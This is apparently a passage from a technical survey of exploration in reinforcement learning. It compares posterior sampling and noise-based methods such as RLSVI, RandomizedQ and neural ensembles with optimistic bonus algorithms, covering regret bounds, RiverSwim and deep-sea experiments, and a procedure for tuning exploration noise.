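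If the learning rate averages about $1/m$ after $m$ visits, old and new targets count equally, and errors in the early targets can compound exponentially over the horizon. An average near $H/m$ avoids this but quickly removes most of the influence of the optimistic starting value. With $H=10$ and one imaginary initial visit, that value's average weight after ten visits is $1/11$ under the $1/m$ rate and about 3 in a million under the $H/m$ rate. RandomizedQ therefore keeps one set of estimates at each rate, periodically resets the slower $1/m$ set to the high starting value, and acts on a weighted average of the two.

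The regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, which matches Q-learning with a Hoeffding bonus and exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $H$. If the best action in every state beats the others by at least a gap $\Delta$, expected regret grows only as a power of $\ln T$, divided by $\Delta$. In grid worlds with 100 and 625 cells and chains of 20 and 50 states, RandomizedQ with $J=20$ had lower regret than Q-learning with a bonus and than two earlier randomised versions. Each comparison averaged only four runs.

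Wang and colleagues found an error in the 2023 analysis of the earlier randomised versions. After several updates, an estimate is a weighted average of its past targets, with random weights that add up to one. The 2023 proof needed each weight to be independent of the earlier ones, which is impossible because the earlier weights determine the last one. Wang and colleagues repaired the argument by adding up the weights in reverse order, and the 2023 regret bound still holds.

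### The methods side by side

The rates leave out constants and logarithms. For the two bandit methods, $T$ counts rounds.

| Method | Type of optimism | Draws | Extra computation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-RLSVI, for comparison | At the start, with probability $\Phi(-1)$ | One per step | None | $d^2H^2\sqrt T$ |
| LSVI-PHE | Every estimate, with high probability | Order $d$ per step | One regression per draw | $d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$ as stated; $d^2H^{3/2}\sqrt T$ after the repair |
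| Absolute Thompson Sampling | On average over the draw | One per round | One more linear maximisation | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |
| Ensemble version | Approaches LinUCB's as $N$ grows | $N$ per round | $2N$ linear maximisations in total | $d\sqrt T$ in the limit; no bound for finite $N$ |
| OPSRL-SSP | Every estimate, with high probability | Logarithmic, for each state and action at each replanning | Planning cost multiplied by the number of draws | $B\sqrt{SAK}$ |
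| RandomizedQ | With high probability, through the high starting values | Logarithmic, at each update | Two sets of $J$ estimates to store and update | $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$ |

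## Comparing randomised and optimistic exploration in practice

Randomised algorithms often do much better than optimistic ones in simulations, although their worst-case regret bounds are at best equally good. In *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) attribute the difference to how the two approaches combine uncertainty from several steps or states.

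### Two examples where bonuses are too large

In their road example, an agent chooses between two roads at the start of each episode. The high road gives a known total reward of 1. On the low road, the mean rewards of the first $\tau$ steps are uncertain, and the agent's beliefs about them are independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon/\sqrt\tau$. Variances of independent quantities add, so the value of the low road has variance $\tau\cdot\varepsilon^2/\tau=\varepsilon^2$ for any $\tau$.

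A typical optimistic algorithm gives each step a bonus of $c$ times its standard deviation, where $c$ sets the degree of optimism. The Bellman recursion adds up these bonuses, so over $\tau$ steps that each have standard deviation $\varepsilon/\sqrt\tau$, the total bonus is $c\varepsilon\sqrt\tau$.

In the next-state example, one action gives a known reward of 1. The other leads to one of $N$ states with equal probability. The agent's beliefs about the values of these states are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. The value of the second action is the average of the $N$ values, so its standard deviation is $\varepsilon$. The optimistic algorithm gives each state a bonus of $c$ standard deviations and averages the bonuses, so the action's bonus is $c\varepsilon\sqrt N$.

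| Example | Action | Expected value | Standard deviation | Typical bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | High road | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roads | Low road | 0 | $\varepsilon$ | $c\varepsilon\sqrt\tau$ |
| Next states | Known outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Next states | One of $N$ states | 0 | $\varepsilon$ | $c\varepsilon\sqrt N$ |

Suppose $c=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\tau=100$. The low road beats the high road only if its value is at least two standard deviations above its mean, which has probability 2.3%. A posterior sampler therefore takes the low road in 2.3% of episodes, whatever $\tau$ is. The optimistic agent gives the low road a bonus of 5 and takes it every time. If the low road's true value is 0, the optimistic agent loses 1 per episode until it has about 25 times as much data as it started with. Lowering $c$ to 0.1 corrects the bonus for a road with 100 uncertain steps but makes it ten times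 too small for a road with one.

The note's next-state example contains two mistakes. It gives the standard deviation of each state's value as $\sqrt N$, which should be $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ to match its table. It also recommends averaging the variances of the next states, which gives $N\varepsilon^2$ and so the same oversized bonus. The variances should be summed and divided by $N^2$.

### What each calculation assumes

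Adding variances is correct if the errors at different steps and states are independent, while adding standard deviations is correct if they are perfectly correlated. Even weak correlation matters over many steps. If every pair of the 100 steps has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the low road rises from $\varepsilon$ to $3.3\varepsilon$, a third of the size of the bonus. Errors can be correlated like this when a prior is wrong in the same direction for many quantities, as in the examples where Thompson sampling gets stuck.

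Worst-case proofs assume nothing about how errors relate to each other, so they must allow for every error being at its worst limit at once. Osband and Van Roy (2016) describe this geometrically in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* Separate limits on each error form a box, while the plausible combinations of independent errors fill an ellipse inside it. With $S$ errors, the corners of the box are too far out by a factor of about $\sqrt S$.

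The shared draw in Single Seed Randomization protects against these corners because its noise adds up exactly as the bonuses do. It has a drawback in the road example, where $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\tau=100$ give the total noise a standard deviation of 5, and the agent takes the low road in 42% of episodes instead of 2.3%. Tabular RLSVI takes the low road at least as often with the noise that Russo's proof requires, since that proof enlarges every independent draw by $\sqrt{HS}$. The two examples therefore support using noise that matches the agent's actual uncertainty, but not the inflated noise for which researchers have proved worst-case bounds.

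The case for sampling is stronger for Bayesian regret. Osband and Van Roy (2016) prove that if an optimistic algorithm has a regret bound $f$ by the usual argument, posterior sampling has Bayesian regret of at most $2f+2$, with the failure probability in $f$ set to $1/T$. The confidence set appears only in the proof, so the sampler never has to construct it.

In principle, an optimistic algorithm could use the ellipse. Osband and Van Roy concede that such an algorithm should perform at least as well as a randomised one, but suspect that it would be computationally intractable. Maximising over ellipsoids is NP-hard even in some linear bandits. UCBVI has since achieved the best worst-case rate with separate bonuses and ordinary planning. But it still adds up its bonuses step by step, so it would also spend too long on the low road.

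### RiverSwim and the chain

The standard version of RiverSwim, in which an agent swims against a current, has six states, with a small reward at the left end and a much larger one upstream at the right end. Osband and colleagues used it in 2013 to compare posterior sampling (PSRL) with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm from 2010. They ran 20 simulations of 10,000 time steps each, some with episodes of 20 steps and some without resets.

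| Setting | PSRL regret | UCRL2 regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of 20 steps | 68.8 | 1,260 | 18 |
| No resets | 106 | 3,640 | 34 |

They also tested random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, drawn from the prior that PSRL used, where the ratios were 5.7 with resets and 15 without. PSRL thus had its largest advantage on RiverSwim, which was not drawn from its prior.

The comparison with UCRL2 understates how well optimistic algorithms can perform, because UCRL2 has especially wide confidence sets. They limit the total error in the transition probabilities, which adds a factor of $\sqrt S$ to the regret bound that UCBVI avoids. A version of UCRL2 with tighter sets did better, though its regret on RiverSwim was still orders of magnitude above PSRL's. In the earlier tests of LSVI-PHE, a tuned bonus did about as well as tuned noise on a longer RiverSwim.

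In 2016, Osband and Van Roy measured how learning time grows with problem size on chains like the one on which epsilon-greedy fails, with $N$ states and $N$ steps per episode. They ran each algorithm with ten seeds for up to ten million episodes, with $N$ up to 100, and recorded when the average regret per episode fell to 0.1.

The experiments compared UCRL2, PSRL and Gaussian PSRL, which has the same form as tabular RLSVI. Gaussian PSRL adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about $H/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits, without the factor $\sqrt{HS}$. When $S=H=N$, the regret rates $HS\sqrt{AT}$ for UCRL2, $H\sqrt{SAT}$ for Gaussian PSRL and $\sqrt{HSAT}$ for PSRL, the last of which was a conjecture, imply learning times that grow like $N^5$, $N^4$ and $N^3$ respectively. The measured slopes matched all three predictions almost exactly. Going from 10 states to 100 therefore multiplies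 the learning time by about 100,000 for UCRL2, 10,000 for Gaussian PSRL and 1,000 for PSRL.

Both randomised algorithms found the optimal policy with every seed at every size. At $N=100$, Gaussian PSRL leaves out a factor of 100, so noise much smaller than the proof requires was enough here. A chain tests whether an agent can explore deeply, but it does not force many errors to line up, so success on it is only weak evidence about the worst case.

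### The deep-sea grids

In their 2017 paper, Osband and colleagues tested RLSVI on the deep-sea problem, where a diver has to move right $N$ times in a row to reach a chest. On a $10\times10$ grid, over five runs with treasure in the chest and five with a bomb, PSRL had the lowest regret, followed by RLSVI and then UCRL2, whose confidence sets they had shrunk to a tenth of the prescribed size.

RLSVI worked with a noise variance of $H^2/25$, or 4. For a problem of this size, the proof requires a variance of about 129,000 at episode 1,000, which makes the standard deviation about 180 times larger.

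Epsilon-greedy needs at least about $2^N$ episodes, as purely random actions do, because the small penalty for moving right makes "left" the greedy action. The learning time, defined as the first episode by which the average regret is below 0.5, grew roughly like $N^5$ for tabular RLSVI and $N^7$ for UCRL2, as the regret bounds suggest.

With linear features, the learning time of RLSVI grew only like $N^2$. This version of the task was easier because the features were built so that some combination of them equals the true optimal value function. Learning time rose in proportion to the number of features per row up to about $2N$, and more slowly beyond that. In tests with random errors added to the features on a $20\times20$ grid, small errors had little effect on RLSVI's regret, but large ones increased it sharply. With 40 features per row, the errors made little difference because that many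 random features can represent any value function on the grid.

### Approximations in neural networks

A neural network has no visit counts, and sampling exactly from a posterior over its weights is intractable, so researchers approximate the random draw.

The best-known approximation is an ensemble, in which the agent trains $K$ networks in parallel, each on its own perturbed copy of the data and with a fixed random network added to its output. Before each episode, the agent picks one network at random and follows it to the end. Osband and colleagues tried values of $K$ from 1 to 40 on a $25\times25$ deep-sea grid with 20 seeds, and the gains levelled off at about $K=20$. The earlier calculation for the best of several independent draws gives a similar number, since at $p=0.159$ the chance that no network is optimistic falls from 42% for $K=5$ to 3% for $K=20$.

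In another experiment, an agent pushes a cart to swing a hanging pole upright. Each push carries a small penalty, and the agent earns a reward only while the pole is upright and steady near the middle of the track. A deep Q-network with epsilon-greedy exploration learned to stay still, however slowly it reduced its rate of random actions. An ensemble of 20 networks with the same architecture learned a near-optimal policy. Ensembles of linear functions or single-layer networks did not, so the task required both deep exploration and a sufficiently flexible value function.

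Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, replaces the ensemble with a single network. Before each episode, the agent generates 50 transitions between random states with random rewards. It updates the network on a randomly weighted mixture of the real and generated data, then keeps it fixed until the episode ends. On a $20\times20$ deep-sea grid with 10 seeds, this agent learned the optimal policy in 602 episodes on average, while an ensemble of 20 networks with random priors took 5,210. A plain deep Q-network, a network with Bayesian regression only on its last layer, and the new method without generated data all failed on all 10 seeds.

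The invented rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5, whereas almost every real reward on the grid is zero or slightly negative. The randomness is therefore biased upwards, unlike the noise in RLSVI, and part of the method's advantage may come from this optimism. However, Osband and colleagues found that an optimistic prior made almost no difference to tabular RLSVI on the same problem. The designer also has to know what the possible states look like and how large the rewards can be to generate the invented data.

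The table shows how learning time grows with the grid size $N$. The experiments use different criteria for having learned, so only the growth is comparable between them.

| Method | Growth | Increase from $N=10$ to $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | $2^N$ | $10^{12}$ times |
| UCRL2, table | $N^7$ | 78,000 times |
| RLSVI, table | $N^5$ | 3,100 times |
| Ensemble with random priors | $N^3$ | 125 times |
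| RLSVI, well-chosen linear features | $N^2$ | 25 times |
| Single network with invented data | $N^{1.45}$ | 10 times |

Other methods put the noise in the network's weights. NoisyNet learns how much noise to add to each weight, Bayes by Backprop learns a probability distribution for each weight, and dropout switches off random units. *EVaDE* (2025) uses Gaussian dropout in a learned reward model to approximate posterior sampling on Atari games. These methods do not ensure that the noise is largest where the agent has least data. Vashishtha tested this by training networks on points in a ring and measuring how much ten sampled models disagreed on the ring and in its empty centre.

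| Method | Disagreement in the hole | Disagreement on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks with invented data | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble without priors | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With Bayes by Backprop, the models' predictions differed from each other slightly less in the region without training data than in the regions with it, so an agent that explores using this noise has no particular reason to visit a place it has never seen.

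Langevin updates need neither an ensemble nor an explicit weight distribution. *Langevin Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) uses them to train the value network of a standard method for continuous control.

Results on harder tasks are mixed. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, tested an ensemble with random priors that sampled one policy per episode. It explored well in a two-dimensional maze but gained little on a $50\times50$ deep-sea grid or a simulated running robot, over five seeds and without task rewards. The deep-sea result is not surprising, because the run lasted only 10,000 episodes. If the number of episodes needed grows like $N^3$, the 5,210 needed at $N=20$ become about 81,000 at $N=50$.

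They also found a flaw in how random priors interact with value learning. If the network is a trainable function $f$ plus a fixed random function $g$, then training $f$ on Bellman targets is the same as training it on the altered reward

$$r+\gamma\,g(s',a')-g(s,a),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The random function thus adds noise to the reward, and the Bellman recursion spreads this noise to other states. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, learns the reward and the random part separately. It also uses the absolute value of the remaining random part, much as folded noise does, and averages it over several draws. The result is a bonus rather than a random draw. DEVOTE beat the ensemble in the maze and on the robot and matched the best competing method on the grid. Its authors do not prove any guarantees for it.

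### Which conditions the approximations drop

The regret proofs rely on conditions that these methods do not meet.

| Method | Source of randomness | Condition it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | One of $K$ networks per episode | Fresh noise in each episode, independent of the data |
| Last-layer regression | Gaussian draw of the last layer's weights | Fixed features in which the true values are linear |
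| Noisy weights and dropout | Random changes to the network | Noise at least as large as the error where data are scarce |
| Langevin updates | Noise in each gradient step | A quadratic loss and enough updates to reach the right distribution |
| Invented data | Random weights and random transitions | Noise with mean zero whose size depends on visit counts |

Each network in an ensemble keeps its own perturbations, so if these make its value estimates too low, the estimates stay too low until new data correct them. All of these methods also take a limited number of gradient steps instead of solving the regression exactly, so the network the agent follows may be far from the best fit to the noisy data. Many also discard old data, so the remaining uncertainty no longer reflects the amount of experience.

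A regret bound for RLSVI does not carry over to its neural versions, so a designer has to test whether the noise still makes the value estimates optimistic often enough.

### How to check the noise in a test run

The test needs a small problem with a known optimum, so that the designer can calculate the pessimism term exactly.

1. Choose a problem such as a $10\times10$ deep-sea grid with treasure, where the optimal value is 0.99. Scramble the action labels separately in each cell. If one action always means "right", as Osband and colleagues point out, a randomly initialised network can find the chest without learning anything. Add noise to the observed rewards, because a deterministic problem rewards using as little exploration noise as possible.
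2. Before each episode, log the agent's estimate at the starting state, the optimal value and the true value of the chosen policy. These three numbers give the pessimism term, the estimation term and the regret.
3. At several checkpoints, freeze the data, redraw the noise 1,000 times and record how often the estimate is at least the optimal value. This measures the probability of optimism given the history, which is what the proofs bound. With an ensemble, count how many of its members are optimistic.
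4. Repeat the run with noise variances that differ by factors of ten, and plot each seed separately. Use about 30 seeds. If one run in ten gets stuck, ten seeds miss the problem 35% of the time and 30 seeds miss it 4% of the time.
5. Tune the bonus of an optimistic algorithm with the same effort.

The experiments in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sweep over ensembles of 1, 2, 8 and 20 value functions and bonus scales of 1, 3 and 10, with 30 runs per setting in most of the small environments.

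Osband and colleagues ran a noise sweep on a $20\times20$ deep-sea grid over 5,000 episodes and 10 seeds. When the rewards had noise of variance 1 and the agent's noise was much smaller, the agent settled on a poor policy in some seeds and never opened the chest, so its regret grew linearly. When the agent's noise was too large, it learned more slowly but did not get stuck in any seed. The best variance for the agent's noise was about equal to that of the reward noise. The statistical bootstrap did about as well as the best variance without tuning. A prior variance that was too small also prevented learning, while a very large one did no harm.

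| What to look at | Too little noise | Too much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Regret curves | Most seeds level off, but a few keep rising in a straight line | All seeds rise steadily and level off late |
| Chosen policy | Hardly changes on the stuck seeds | Keeps changing, even where the agent has plenty of data |
| Optimistic redraws | Almost none on the stuck seeds | Around half or more |
| Estimates at the start | Below the optimal value in nearly every redraw | Often above the largest possible return |

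A low share of optimistic redraws may mean that the agent is stuck, but does not prove it. In the earlier two-action example, with true values of 0.9 and 1 and an estimate of 0.8 for the better action, noise of standard deviation 0.05 makes the estimate optimistic in only about 3 of 100,000 rounds. The agent still tries the better action about once in 44 rounds, because the noisy value only has to exceed 0.9. With noise of standard deviation 0.025, it tries the better action about once in 32,000 rounds, so most runs of a few thousand rounds look stuck. Visit counts for the optimal actions distinguish these cases. Late in a run, a low share is harmless if the regret per episode is already close to zero.

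The sweep over noise levels can start at the variance of a single regression target, which is at most $H^2/4$ if returns lie between 0 and $H$. If several levels perform about equally well, the largest is the safest choice, because too much noise delays learning but too little can stop it. The chosen level may not suit another environment, as the tests of LSVI-PHE showed.
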